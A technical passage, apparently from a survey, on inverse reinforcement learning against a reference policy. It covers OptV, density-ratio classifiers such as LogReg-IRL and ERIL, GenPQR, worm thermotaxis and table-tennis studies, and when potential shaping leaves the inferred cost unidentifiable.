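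L is convex in the weights w when the bumps are fixed, but it is not convex in the bump parameters θ. OptVA therefore finds the best weights for the current bumps, changes θ in the direction that reduces L, and repeats. The gradient with respect to θ is simple because, at the best weights, a small change in w has no first-order effect on L.

A non-convex fit needs a good starting point, and the recordings provide one. OptVA clusters the recorded states and places a bump at the centre of each cluster. This assumes that an optimal controller spends most of its time in good regions, where V needs the most detail. A forward solver has no recordings to use in this way. The method's weak point is the normaliser, which is now an integral over all possible next states. Dvijotham and Todorov approximate it by a sum over a small grid, which is not feasible in high dimensions.

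### How well the fits worked

Of the three main tests, only the metronome test used sampled transitions.

| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world with obstacles | Exact visit frequencies | Inferred policy's cost 6% above optimal at size 9, 0.3% at size 40 |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | Exact optimal transition probabilities | Average cost 13.06, against 57.21 and 41.15 for two earlier methods |
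| Swinging a pendulum like a metronome | 12,000 sampled transitions | Poor with a lookup table, good with ten adapted bumps |

In the grid world used above to test embedding, OptQ gave the same result as OptV but was about 20 times slower. Two of the earlier methods recovered the policy exactly but did not recover a cost, and a third, by Ng and Russell, gave a value function very different from the true one. However, the discount factor was 0.5, which makes the effective horizon only two steps, so the small errors are weak evidence about tasks that require planning many steps ahead.

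The upright pendulum matched OptV's assumptions, and the relative error in the recovered policy was below one in a billion. Because OptV was given exact probabilities, this mainly confirms that the equations and the optimiser work. The comparison with two earlier methods was also somewhat unequal, because they had to choose from discrete control levels. The method by Syed and others had 70 levels, and the one by Abbeel and Ng had 10 to keep the running time down.

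The metronome test, in which the pendulum had to keep moving at a constant speed in either direction, is the most informative for someone with real recordings. A lookup table has too many entries for 12,000 transitions to fill reliably. On the 70-by-70 grid used for the upright pendulum, for example, there would be about 2.4 transitions per cell. With ten bumps in their starting positions, the fitted value function only vaguely resembled the true one, and adapting the bumps improved the fit substantially. With finite data, the result therefore depended on generalising well between states, even in two dimensions.

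OptV did less well in an outside test. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, compared it with their own method on moving a point across a plane and on controlling a simulated robot arm. They judged each inferred reward by the paths it produced from 32 new starting states. OptV generalised poorly to parts of the space that the examples didn't cover, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of arm joints. The set-up suited methods that fit a reward, because the supplied features described the true reward well and OptV couldn't use them. But this situation is common in practice, because people can often list what a cost might depend on, such as distance to an obstacle, while few could write down features of a value function.

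Osa and colleagues add that a learned reward can be reused under different dynamics, which is difficult for a value function. The cost formula partly overcomes this difficulty, since the analyst can compute q from V and then solve the problem under the new dynamics. But q is the small difference between the value now and the value one step later, so even small errors in V can be large relative to q. Dividing by the pendulum's time step of 0.1 turns an error of 0.05 in that difference into an error of 0.5 in the cost per unit of time.

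Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, fit the recorded actions instead, which removes the assumption that the agent can choose any permitted distribution over next states. If the cost depends only on the state, and the reference differs from the agent only in its policy b, the function to minimise becomes

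L(V) = Σ_n E[V(x′)|x_n,a_n] + Σ_n log Σ_a b(a|x_n) exp( −E[V(x′)|x_n,a] )

The expectations are linear in V, so L is still convex, but the analyst needs recorded actions and the transition probabilities for each action. On a simulated pendulum with about 300 recorded steps, the method took 40 seconds on average, compared with 25 and 28 minutes for two maximum-entropy methods. It also recovered the cost more accurately. However, the recorded controller planned only one step ahead, so the test involved no long-term value.

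### Worms on a temperature gradient

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied OptV to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm common in laboratories. Worms raised at 20°C with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, while those raised there without food avoid it. These preferences don't show how the worms steer. They might respond only to the current temperature, or also to whether it is getting warmer or colder.

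The researchers placed 80 to 150 worms at a time on an agar plate with a steady temperature gradient and tracked each worm for an hour. They used three gradients, centred at 17, 20 and 23°C. They defined the state as the temperature T and its rate of change dT. They left out the worm's location because a worm cannot tell where it is on the plate.

A worm without a goal is assumed to keep moving roughly as it was, so that goal-directed movement can be separated from momentum. Under these passive dynamics, the next temperature is T + dT Δt plus Gaussian noise, where T is the current temperature, dT is its rate of change and Δt is the time between observations. The next rate of change is dT plus Gaussian noise. The value function is then fitted to account for any systematic departure from these dynamics. For example, if worms below 20°C turn towards warmth more often than they would through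 momentum alone, the fit assigns better values to warming states at those temperatures.

Yamaguchi and colleagues divided the states into a grid and added a penalty on differences in value between neighbouring cells, which keeps the problem convex. On artificial data with a known value function, the penalty reduced the squared error of the recovered policy by 88%.

| Worms | Behaviour | Fitted desirability exp(−V) |
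|---|---|---|
| Fed | Gather near 20°C | Highest at 20°C with no change in temperature; warming favoured below 20°C and cooling above it |
| Starved | Disperse towards colder areas | Lower at 20°C than at surrounding temperatures; warming or cooling not favoured as a way to escape |
| Without AFD neurons | Move towards the cold | Rises as temperature falls, with no clear dependence on its rate of change |
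| Without AWC or ASI neurons | Similar to fed worms | Similar to fed worms |

The fed worms' value function had two ridges. The diagonal ridge corresponds to heading towards 20°C, at a preferred rate of temperature change that depends on the current temperature. The horizontal ridge, at dT = 0, corresponds to moving along a line of constant temperature, a behaviour earlier researchers had observed directly. The starved worms' function had only the horizontal ridge. The result for worms without AFD neurons fits earlier evidence that these neurons respond to the rate of temperature change.

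The researchers checked the fed worms' value function in several ways. A model with both T and dT predicted held-out transitions better than one with T alone (p = 0.0002). Simulated worms that followed the fitted policy from 15, 20 and 25°C converged on 20°C. Both ridges were stronger in the real data than in fits to 1,000 surrogate data sets, which scrambled the temperature series but preserved their autocorrelation (p < 0.001). The value function of worms without ASI neurons, which behave normally on the gradient, had the same two ridges. Worms occasionally make sharp turns, but these contribute so few data points that the value function describes only gradual steering.

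These checks don't establish that the assumed passive dynamics are right. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that the passive distribution can be chosen freely, and the algorithm does allow this, but the interpretation of the fitted value function depends on the choice. They did not record worms moving without a goal, and they set the noise widths by cross-validation on the same recordings they were trying to explain.

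A simple calculation shows how this could mislead. Imagine a worm with no preferences, whose dT shrinks by a tenth at each step and then receives noise with variance s². Random wandering has roughly this effect, because a worm that keeps changing direction doesn't go on warming or cooling at the same rate. Now suppose the analyst assumes that dT persists unchanged, with noise variance s²/0.9. The value function

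V(dT) = 0.05 (dT/s)²

then reproduces this worm's behaviour exactly. It is lowest at dT = 0, so the worm appears to like constant temperatures although it has no preferences at all. Cross-validation would favour this noise width, since no other predicts better.

The surrogate data partly protect against this error. They preserve the autocorrelation of the real series, so dT should drift back towards zero in them too, but the horizontal ridge was stronger in the real worms. This suggests a genuine preference, although ordinary wandering may still contribute to the ridge's height. Comparisons between groups are safer, because a wrong reference affects both value functions similarly if the worms wander alike, but starvation might change how they wander. Recording fed and starved worms on plates with no temperature gradient would show how each group's direction drifts without one, and the analyst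 could use that to calculate the passive changes in temperature.

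## How can the ratio be learned from two sets of recordings?

Recordings of worms on a plate without a temperature gradient could replace the assumed formula for their passive dynamics. More generally, whenever one set of recordings shows the baseline (the reference behaviour) and another shows a better or optimal agent, the analyst can compare the two sets directly, without a model of the environment.

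### Matching an expert's averages

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare whole trajectories. The analyst lists features on which the cost might depend, such as how often a car leaves the track. Let f_i(τ) be the total of feature i along a trajectory τ, and f̂_i its average over the expert's trajectories. Like maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method matches these averages, but instead of the distribution with the greatest entropy it picks the distribution P that is closest to the baseline distribution p_b:

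minimise KL( P ‖ p_b ) subject to | E_P[f_i] − f̂_i | ≤ ε_i for every feature i

The tolerances ε_i allow for sampling error in the expert's averages and shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. In terms of costs, the solution is

P(τ) = p_b(τ) exp( −Σ_i w_i f_i(τ) ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If Σ w_i f_i(τ) is the total cost of the trajectory in units of λ, this is the optimal trajectory distribution from the path-integral formula, and −λ log Z is the optimal value of the start.

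In the example with two exits, the baseline ends at R half the time and the optimal agent ends there 11.9% of the time. With a single feature that counts arrivals at R, the fitted weight is 2, the true difference in cost. With a tolerance of 0.05, the fit would stop when the predicted share of arrivals at R reached 16.9%, which gives a weight of 1.6. The tolerances therefore bring the inferred costs closer to zero.

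With many features, the method finds the weights by following a gradient. Tolerances aside, it raises w_i when the average of feature i under P exceeds the expert's and lowers w_i when the average falls short. Trajectories sampled by any policy μ that takes all the baseline's actions can supply the average under P:

E_P[f_i] ≈ Σ_τ ω(τ) f_i(τ) / Σ_τ ω(τ)

ω(τ) = exp( −Σ_i w_i f_i(τ) ) × Π_t b(a_t|x_t)/μ(a_t|x_t)

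The transition probabilities cancel again, so the method needs no model. In long tasks a few trajectories can dominate both sums, as they did when the cost was known.

Because P reweights whole trajectories, it also reweights outcomes that are due to chance. Suppose the agent chooses between two buttons, L and R, and each leads to the exit of the same name 70% of the time and to the other exit otherwise. Exit R costs 10 more than exit L, and λ is 1. The optimal agent presses L 98% of the time but still ends at exit R on 31% of its trips. The fitted weight for R has the right sign but is 0.8 instead of 10, because the method treats those 31% as the agent's choice.

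### Racing, a grid world and a ball in a cup

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks and one with recorded human movements.

| Task | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a racetrack, 5,100 states | 10 | Nearly optimal driving |
| 50 × 50 grid with random penalties | 10 | Reward similar to the expert's after 10 further random trajectories |
| Tossing a ball into a cup, 290 features | 10 | Success rate of 100% with 1,000 sampled trajectories |

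On the racetrack, a maximum-entropy method that learned a model of the car did equally well, but it received a list of the possible next states and only had to estimate how often each action succeeded. In the grid world, it had to learn more from the same kind of data. Its inaccurate model led it to miss the high reward at the goal, and its policy earned nothing on average.

Transitions were random in both simulations, and moves in the grid succeeded 70% of the time, as in the example with the buttons. The good results suggest that an error in the size of the weights often does little harm to the resulting policy. However, the researchers used the true transition probabilities to compute each policy from the inferred reward. This is a fair way to compare rewards, but someone with only recordings couldn't do it.

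The ball-in-a-cup task had no accurate model, so the method was compared with another model-free method, which needed more samples. The features included whether the ball was in the cup, so the method didn't have to learn the goal. The policy search also started from slightly altered human movements, which makes the 100% less impressive.

### When nobody can write down the baseline

Sanghvi and colleagues object that the baseline policy is generally unknown, and that the method can't be applied without it. The objection holds if the sampled trajectories come from some other policy, since the weights ω then contain b(a|x). If the trajectories come from the baseline itself, every factor b/μ equals 1, so recordings of the baseline are enough and no formula for b is needed. The analyst still has to decide whose behaviour should count as the baseline.

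One entirely offline example comes from table tennis. In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) used motion capture to record five novices and two club players, each playing the same skilled opponent. Only one club player beat this opponent, winning 41 of 75 rallies. The researchers treated that player as the expert and the other six as non-optimal. The non-optimal set also included the expert's cooperative game, in which the aim was to keep the ball in play.

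The features described where the ball landed, its speed and angles, and its distance from the opponent. The paper calls its reference distribution uniform, but the algorithm weights each non-optimal rally equally before applying the exponential, so the baseline is in effect the behaviour of the non-optimal players. The researchers left out one player at a time, fitted the reward to the rest, and calculated how far that player's average reward fell below the expert's. They excluded the feature for winning or losing the rally from this comparison.

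| Player | Points won and lost | Shortfall in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 13–33 | 0.70 |
| Naive 2 | 17–33 | 0.11 |
| Naive 3 | 10–33 | 0.60 |
| Naive 4 | 5–33 | 0.80 |
| Naive 5 | 17–33 | 0.42 |
| Skilled 1 | 20–33 | 0.31 |

The correlation between points won and the shortfall is −0.83. This is encouraging because the reward does not depend on who won, but the correlation is based on six players. The expert's cooperative game had a shortfall of 0.55, so the reward also distinguished between two styles of play by the same person.

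Naive 2 is the exception, a novice whose choices looked almost like the expert's. Muelling and colleagues suggest that this player either chose well but executed badly, or differed from the expert in ways the features did not capture. The data can't fully separate choice from execution, because the recorded action is where the ball went, not where the player aimed.

The fitted reward also suggested a strategy. The expert played diagonally to the far backhand side, which drew the opponent to the left, and then increased the distance between the ball and the opponent's racket. The other players who used the diagonal shot did not follow it up this way. With one expert and one opponent, it isn't possible to tell whether the strategy works in general or only against that opponent.

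### Guessing which set a recording came from

Another way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to guess which set each recording belongs to. Suppose the depot has 1,000 of the ordinary driver's choices at junction A and 100 of the excellent driver's. The ordinary driver chose the high street 500 times and the excellent driver 91 times, so the odds that a high-street choice came from the excellent driver are 91/500, or 0.182. Multiplying by 10, because the ordinary driver's set is 10 times larger, gives the ratio of 1.82. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) derives this relation from Bayes' theorem and builds on methods that go back to 1998. The classifier adds nothing when the choices can be counted in a table, but it can generalise when the states are images or joint angles and no state occurs twice.

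The method has trouble when the two sets hardly overlap. At junction B, the optimal driver with λ = 1 takes the detour about once in 3,000 trips, so a sample of 1,000 such trips has a 72% chance of containing no detour. If it contains none, the classifier's score keeps improving as the detour's log ratio becomes more negative, and only a penalty on large weights limits this. The size of that penalty, which the analyst chooses, then determines the inferred cost of the detour.

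*Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) calls this problem a "density chasm". When most ratios are extreme, it takes many samples to tell a good estimator from a poor one. One proposed remedy is to estimate several smaller ratios between intermediate distributions. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical evidence of severe bias when the samples differ in size or overlap poorly. The paper instead estimates 2r/(1 + r), where r is the ordinary ratio. This quantity is more stable because it never exceeds 2. But it is less useful for recovering values, because ratios of 100 and 1,000 become 1.98 and 1.998, while the corresponding advantages differ by 2.3λ.

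A guarantee for the ratio doesn't automatically extend to its logarithm either. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that if the two true distributions belong to the same exponential family (such as Gaussians with a common covariance), logistic regression can recover the ratio of two distributions that are each close to the true ones. Two distributions are close if their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is small. If the detour's probability falls from 0.0003 to 0.000003, this distance is only about 0.0003, but the log ratio changes by 4.6.

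### A classifier made of a cost and a value

An ordinary classifier returns a log ratio, and the analyst still has to split it into cost and value. In Uchibe's method, LogReg-IRL, the classifier itself is made of a cost network and a value network, so training it produces both. The data are pairs of successive states (x, y), without actions. The classifier gives each pair a score:

s(x,y) = f(x) + V(x) − q(x) − γV(y)

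Here V and q are in units of λ. The last three terms are the log ratio of the transition probabilities, by the identity for discounted problems. The first term, f(x), is the log ratio of how often the two sets contain state x. It is needed because an expert visits different states, and a classifier that sees whole pairs can also use that difference.

Training has two stages. A classifier that sees only x learns f, and then a second classifier learns q and V while f stays fixed. Both minimise the same kind of loss:

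−(1/N_b) Σ log σ(−s) over baseline pairs − (1/N_e) Σ log σ(s) over expert pairs + a penalty on large weights

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the expert, and N_b and N_e are the sizes of the two sets. The loss is small when the scores are high for expert pairs and low for baseline pairs. With unlimited data and a negligible penalty, the best score is exactly the log ratio of the pair's probabilities in the two sets.

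In the OptV example above with an early state A, the second set of recordings can stand in for the passive probabilities, which the analyst no longer knows. The analyst has the same 1,000 expert trips and also 1,000 baseline trips, of which 500 went to M, 250 to L and 250 to R.

| Transition | Expert share | Baseline share | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to M | 0.638 | 0.5 | 0.244 |
| A to S | 0.362 | 0.5 | −0.323 |
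| S to L | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.567 |
| S to R | 0.119 | 0.5 | −1.437 |

L is known to cost 0 and M to cost 1. The two transitions from A give V(S) = 1 + 0.244 + 0.323 = 1.57. Those from S give V(R) = 0.567 + 1.437 = 2.00 and q(S) = 1.57 − 0.567 = 1.00. These match OptV's answers. If the analyst left out f, the cost of S would be estimated as 1.23, because S makes up 27% of the expert's recorded departures but 33% of the baseline's, and the classifier would count S's lower share in the expert's recordings as a cost.

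OptV has to compute a normaliser for every state. LogReg-IRL avoids this because its cost network can output whatever value makes the scores fit. However, when data are limited, the fitted probabilities are not guaranteed to sum to 1. An analyst can check this by averaging exp(V(x) − q(x) − γV(y)) over baseline transitions from similar states. The average should be close to 1, as it is for S, where 0.5 × 1.762 + 0.5 × 0.238 = 1.

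*Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, a patent, compares an earlier form of the method with OptV on a simulated pendulum. The earlier form estimates the ratio first and then finds q and V by least squares. With only 300 transitions in each set, all four variants recovered the cost more accurately than OptV in every setting. Logistic regression did best, though not significantly better than two of the others. OptV had to estimate the passive dynamics from the same 300 transitions, so the result is little evidence about problems in which they are known. For cases with no baseline data, the patent suggests a uniform distribution over next states, which is physically implausible for a pendulum because it can't jump to an arbitrary position.

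### Atari and Reversi

Uchibe tested LogReg-IRL on six Atari games, using 1.5 million frames of play by three people as the expert set. Random play was a poor baseline because the games ended too early. Uchibe therefore returned to every state in the human recordings, took one random action there and recorded what followed. Both sets then contained the same starting states, so f was zero and the first classifier was unnecessary.

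This baseline required a simulator that could continue from any recorded state, so the test was not offline. Uchibe notes that sampling from recorded states in this way isn't always possible in real applications. A hospital, for example, can't return a patient to an earlier state and try a random treatment.

To judge the results, Uchibe trained new agents on the games, with or without the inferred value function as a starting point.

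| What the new agent received | Result |
|---|---|
| Game score and inferred value | Best learning performance in all six games |
| Game score only | Slower learning |
| Inferred reward and inferred value | Worse than with the game score by the end of training, but slightly better than the human players at Enduro and Seaquest |
| Inferred reward only | Slower than with the inferred value |

A rival method that compared whole trajectories did extremely poorly, possibly because the trajectories varied in length. Uchibe points out that starting from a value function is equivalent to potential shaping, which can speed up learning. The faster learning is therefore good evidence that the inferred values rank states usefully, but weaker evidence that they are accurate.

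In the board game Reversi, Uchibe had three computer players compete: one random, one with hand-set weights for the squares of the board, and one with weights found by simulated evolution. The expert set contained 100,000 transitions by the winners, and the baseline contained 100,000 from games between random players. The two sets contained different positions, so this test did use the correction f. Estimating the reward took 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5 hours for a method that solved the forward problem repeatedly.

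Agents trained with both the inferred reward and the inferred value learned fastest and won most often, even against the players that had produced the data. With the inferred value and the true reward (a win, a tie or a loss at the end), an agent needed about 30,000 games to overtake the two stronger players. Uchibe suggests that the inferred reward helped because it gave information at every move. These agents learned by playing new games, so only the inference was offline.

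Selecting winners is useful beyond Reversi. Suppose all the players had been random. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a transition from x to y in won games divided by its probability in all games is P(win|y)/P(win|x). The logarithm of this ratio is V(x) − V(y) with V = −log P(win), which is the path-integral value when winning has zero cost and losing has infinite cost. An analyst with one set of poor recordings can therefore create a second set by selecting the successes, if it is known which ones succeeded. The earlier warning about luck applies here too, since some wins are due to the opponent's mistakes.

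Uchibe names the choice of baseline as a major limitation, because the estimated reward and value depend heavily on it.

### Letting the learner supply the baseline

In *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, Uchibe and Kenji Doya responded to this limitation with ERIL (entropy-regularized imitation learning). A learner acts in the environment, and its transitions serve as the baseline. Two classifiers, one for states and one for transitions with their actions, compare the learner's data with the expert's and update the reward and value. The learner then improves its policy and collects new data. LogReg-IRL's classifier is a special case of ERIL's.

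In ERIL, the moving baseline changes the meaning of the inferred cost only slightly from round to round, because the agent in the model also receives a bonus for random behaviour. At the settings used in the simulated tasks, the effective baseline is proportional to the learner's policy raised to the power 1/11. If the learner chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the effective baseline gives them probabilities of 55% and 45%.

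In six simulated control tasks, ERIL needed fewer interactions with the environment than earlier imitation methods. But behaviour cloning, which needs no interactions, also came close to the expert's performance with 25 demonstrations. Removing the state classifier made no significant difference in the simulated task where Uchibe and Doya tried it, but it lowered the final performance of a real robot arm, which started from five positions while the expert data covered only three. One would expect this if the correction matters mainly when the two sets cover different states.

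Uchibe and Doya also recorded seven people balancing a long pole and a short pole, but did not record the forces they applied. The version of ERIL that uses LogReg-IRL's classifier predicted held-out movements better than the alternatives. The policy inferred from the best performer's movements with the short pole also predicted that person's movements with the long pole well, but this was not the case for another participant. Uchibe and Doya conclude that the best performer pursued similar goals with both poles.

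Their data included people who failed to balance the pole, whereas the earlier patent had left out two such participants. Including them is reasonable for predicting movements but harder to defend for learning what these people wanted, because the model is fitted as if they meant to fail. ERIL also needs new data in every round, so someone with a fixed set of recordings can't use it unless they build a simulator.

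### From the ratio to the value by regression

LogReg-IRL can separate cost from value partly because its cost depends only on the state. If the cost also depends on the action, a change in the cost can offset any error in V, so the analyst needs more information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) assumes that the analyst knows the average cost m(x) in each state under some chosen distribution ν(a|x) over actions. For example, m(x) could be the cost of a single action, such as doing nothing.

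Averaging the identity over ν gives

V(x) = m(x) + Σ_a ν(a|x) [ λ log( π*(a|x)/b(a|x) ) + γ E[V(x′)|x,a] ]

This is the ordinary equation for evaluating the policy ν, with the known cost and the log ratio in place of the immediate cost. It contains no minimum and no exponential, so standard regression methods can solve it. For instance, suppose the analyst knows that the ring road from junction A takes 10 minutes but doesn't know how long any other road takes. The excellent driver takes the ring road 9% of the time and the ordinary driver 50%, so with λ = 1 minute, V(A) = 10 + log 0.18, or 8.29 minutes, which is the correct charged value.

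The paper uses a uniform reference, so it needs only one set of recordings, from an agent that is optimal relative to that reference. The method, GenPQR, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, which gives log π.
2. Start with a value estimate of zero. For each recorded transition, add the known cost, the log probability of the action and the discounted current estimate at the next state. Fit a regression to these totals, use it as the new estimate, and repeat.
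3. Compute the cost of each action from the fitted function.

With two sets of recordings, an analyst could replace log π with a classifier's estimate of the log ratio and leave the other steps unchanged. The second set is essential when the recorded agent performs poorly, because an analyst using GenPQR alone would mistake the ordinary driver's bad habits for preferences.

The paper bounds the error of the recovered cost by

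√C₁ × [ regression error + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × error in log π ]

where the errors are root-mean-square averages over the recorded behaviour. C₁ is the largest ratio of ν to the recorded policy, and C₂ measures more broadly how well the recordings cover the behaviour of ν. Even with perfect coverage, when both constants are 1, a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the error in log π by 100. An average error of 0.01 in the classifier could then become an error of 1 in the cost. The bound also worsens when some actions are rare, because their log probabilities are hard to estimate. The analyst can at least choose ν to favour actions that occur often in the recordings.

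In simulations, GenPQR did better than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns its value estimate only from transitions in which the agent took the action of known cost. With 200 trajectories and few such transitions, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and more frequent use of that action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 because it learns from transitions with every action.

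Another experiment combined a set of recordings that had states and actions but no rewards with a set that had states and rewards but no actions. A hospital might have such data if one database lists treatments and another lists outcomes. The second set gives the average reward in each state under the recorded policy, which is the extra fact GenPQR needs. With 100 trajectories in the second set, the combination was no more accurate than knowing the reward of one action. With 5,000, it cut the error from 0.44 to 0.21. Both sets came from the same policy in the same environment. If the two hospital databases covered different doctors, the average reward in one would no longer match the choices in the other.

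## When does the ratio fix a single objective?

Suppose an analyst knows the exact ratio of the optimal to the reference policy for every action in every state, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor and λ. The identity then gives every advantage. The advantages determine the optimal policy, but many pairs of value function and cost have the same advantages.

### What can be added to V

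Choose any bounded function φ(x) and change the cost to

c′(x,a) = c(x,a) + φ(x) − γ E[φ(x′)]

where x′ is the state that follows. If the new optimal value is V + φ, the new cost of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards is

Q′(x,a) = c′(x,a) + γ E[V(x′) + φ(x′)] = Q(x,a) + φ(x)

because the terms in φ(x′) cancel. Every Q at state x rises by the same φ(x), so their soft minimum rises by φ(x) too. V + φ therefore satisfies the optimality equation for c′, which has only one solution when γ is below 1 or when every trajectory ends at a known terminal cost. The advantage V − Q has not changed, and neither has any ratio. This change of cost is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and others analysed in 1999.

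For the delivery driver with λ at 1 minute, all three rows of this table give the same ratios.

| | Ring road | High street | Bridge | Detour | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 10 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| V(B) raised by 5 | 10 | −1 | 8 | 16 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| V set to zero | 1.7 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 |

The second row subtracts 5 minutes from the cost of reaching junction B and adds 5 minutes to the cost of leaving it. In the third row, each road's cost is −λ times its log ratio. The high street and bridge together cost 3 minutes less than the ring road in every row.

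Shaping is also the only freedom. Kang states the theorem as follows. Two bounded costs c₁ and c₂ have the same optimal policy if and only if some bounded function φ satisfies

c₁(x,a) − c₂(x,a) = φ(x) − γ E[φ(x′)] for every state and action

Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for economists' models of repeated choice, and to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). The calculation above proves one direction. For the other, subtracting the identity for c₂ from the identity for c₁ cancels the log ratios and leaves the equation in the theorem, with φ = V₁ − V₂. Kang's version uses a uniform reference policy, but the same proof works for any known b that gives every action positive probability.

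Cao and colleagues show the size of the gap by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown costs, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves one number missing per state, which the n values V(x) would supply.

### Why it matters which cost the analyst recovers

As long as the roads stay the same, the three rows of the table are equally good. Suppose roadworks divert the high street to junction D, from which a single road reaches the customer in 8 minutes. With the true costs, the high street takes 4 + 8 = 12 minutes, so the ring road is better. With the costs in the second row, the total is −1 + 8 = 7 minutes, so a planner would wrongly send the van down the high street. Knowing V doesn't help, since V(A) = 8.3 is based on the high street leading to B. An analyst who expects conditions to change therefore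 needs the cost as well as the value.

Ng and his co-authors proved that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, provided the term φ(x) − γφ(x′) is computed from the transitions that actually occur. After the diversion, the shaped cost of the high street should return to 4, because φ is zero at A and at D. An analyst who has recovered only the number −1 can't make this correction without knowing φ.

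Economists have long had the same concern. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to past decisions may fail under new rules. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. An analyst can't tell from past trades how investors would respond to the tax without inferring their preferences.

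### Assumptions that remove the freedom

An assumption fixes the cost if it rules out every φ except zero, and fixes it up to a constant if it rules out every φ that varies between states.

Knowing the cost of one action in every state is enough to fix a single objective. If c₁ and c₂ agree on the known action, the theorem gives φ(x) = γ E[φ(x′)] for that action. The right-hand side is at most γ max|φ| in absolute value, so max|φ| ≤ γ max|φ|. Because γ < 1, this is possible only if φ is zero everywhere. The regression method GenPQR relies on this kind of assumption. Kang's example is John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, where the known action is to replace the engine.

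Kang calls this assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because it excludes no pattern of choices. This holds in the environment where the recordings were made. But if the analyst sets the action's cost to zero when its true cost varies from state to state, the recovered cost is a shaped version of the true one and can fail under new dynamics, as the −1 minute for the high street did.

Known terminal costs do much less. They force φ to be zero at the terminal states and leave it free everywhere else. All three rows of the driver's table, for instance, assign a cost of zero to the customer's door. Cao and colleagues show that terminal costs are more useful when the task lasts a fixed number of steps and the running cost doesn't change over time. The optimal policy then depends on how many steps remain, so each step is a different problem with the same cost. Let g be the known terminal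 cost, and let π₁, V₁ and π₂, V₂ be the optimal policies and values with one and two steps left. Subtracting the two identities removes the unknown cost:

λ log( π₂(a|x) / π₁(a|x) ) = V₂(x) − V₁(x) − γ E[ V₁(x′) − g(x′) ]

Comparing two actions in the same state then gives the difference in V₁ between the states they lead to. With enough steps, these differences can determine the cost up to a constant. For this to work, the agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions must divide its time among the states in sufficiently different ways. Seven steps are enough in one of Cao and colleagues' examples, where state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. If the running cost may change over time, the terminal costs do not determine any of the earlier costs.

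A third assumption is that the cost depends only on the state. The change φ(x) − γ E[φ(x′)] must then be the same for every action, so the expected value of φ at the next state can't depend on the action. The cost is unique up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ones with this property.

When each action has one definite result, φ must take the same value at any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues call such states linked, and they also count states as linked if a chain of these links joins them. If all the states are linked, φ is constant. This is not the case on a chessboard where a piece moves one square up, down, left or right. Every move takes the piece to a square of the other colour, so no chain joins black squares to white ones. The analyst can therefore add 1 to V on every black square and adjust the costs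 to match without changing any ratio. Letting the piece stay put on just one square would be enough to link the colours.

The condition is stricter when transitions are random. Suppose one button leads to state M and another leads to L or R with equal probability. All three states are linked, but raising V(L) by 1 and lowering V(R) by 1 doesn't change the expected value of V after either button. Linking is sufficient if every state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

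The analyst can partly test whether a cost depends only on the state, because comparing actions usually gives more equations than unknown values. For the delivery driver, these equations are inconsistent. Both roads from junction B lead to the customer, so a cost that depended only on the state would make the optimal driver indifferent between the bridge and the detour.

Kang applies these conditions to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Justin Fu and others introduced in 2017. Like Uchibe's method, it trains a classifier built from a reward and a value-like potential. Kang proves that the classifier recovers the true reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are all linked and training reaches its exact optimum. When transitions are random, the classifier's score contains the value of the state that occurred,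 while the advantage contains an expected value, so a perfect fit may not exist. Later versions fix this mismatch by using a learned model to compute the expectation, but the analyst still needs the condition on the dynamics to separate reward from potential.

### The same cost in two environments

Recordings of the excellent driver on days with the diversion would have shown that the cost of −1 was false. On ordinary days, the high street's log ratio is 2.31 above the ring road's. On diverted days, the high street takes 2 minutes longer than the ring road, so its log ratio is 2 below the ring road's. The diversion changes only where the high street leads, so the total shift of 4.31 equals V(D) − V(B). If the analyst knows that V(D) is 8, V(B) must be 3.69, which rules out the second and third rows of the table.

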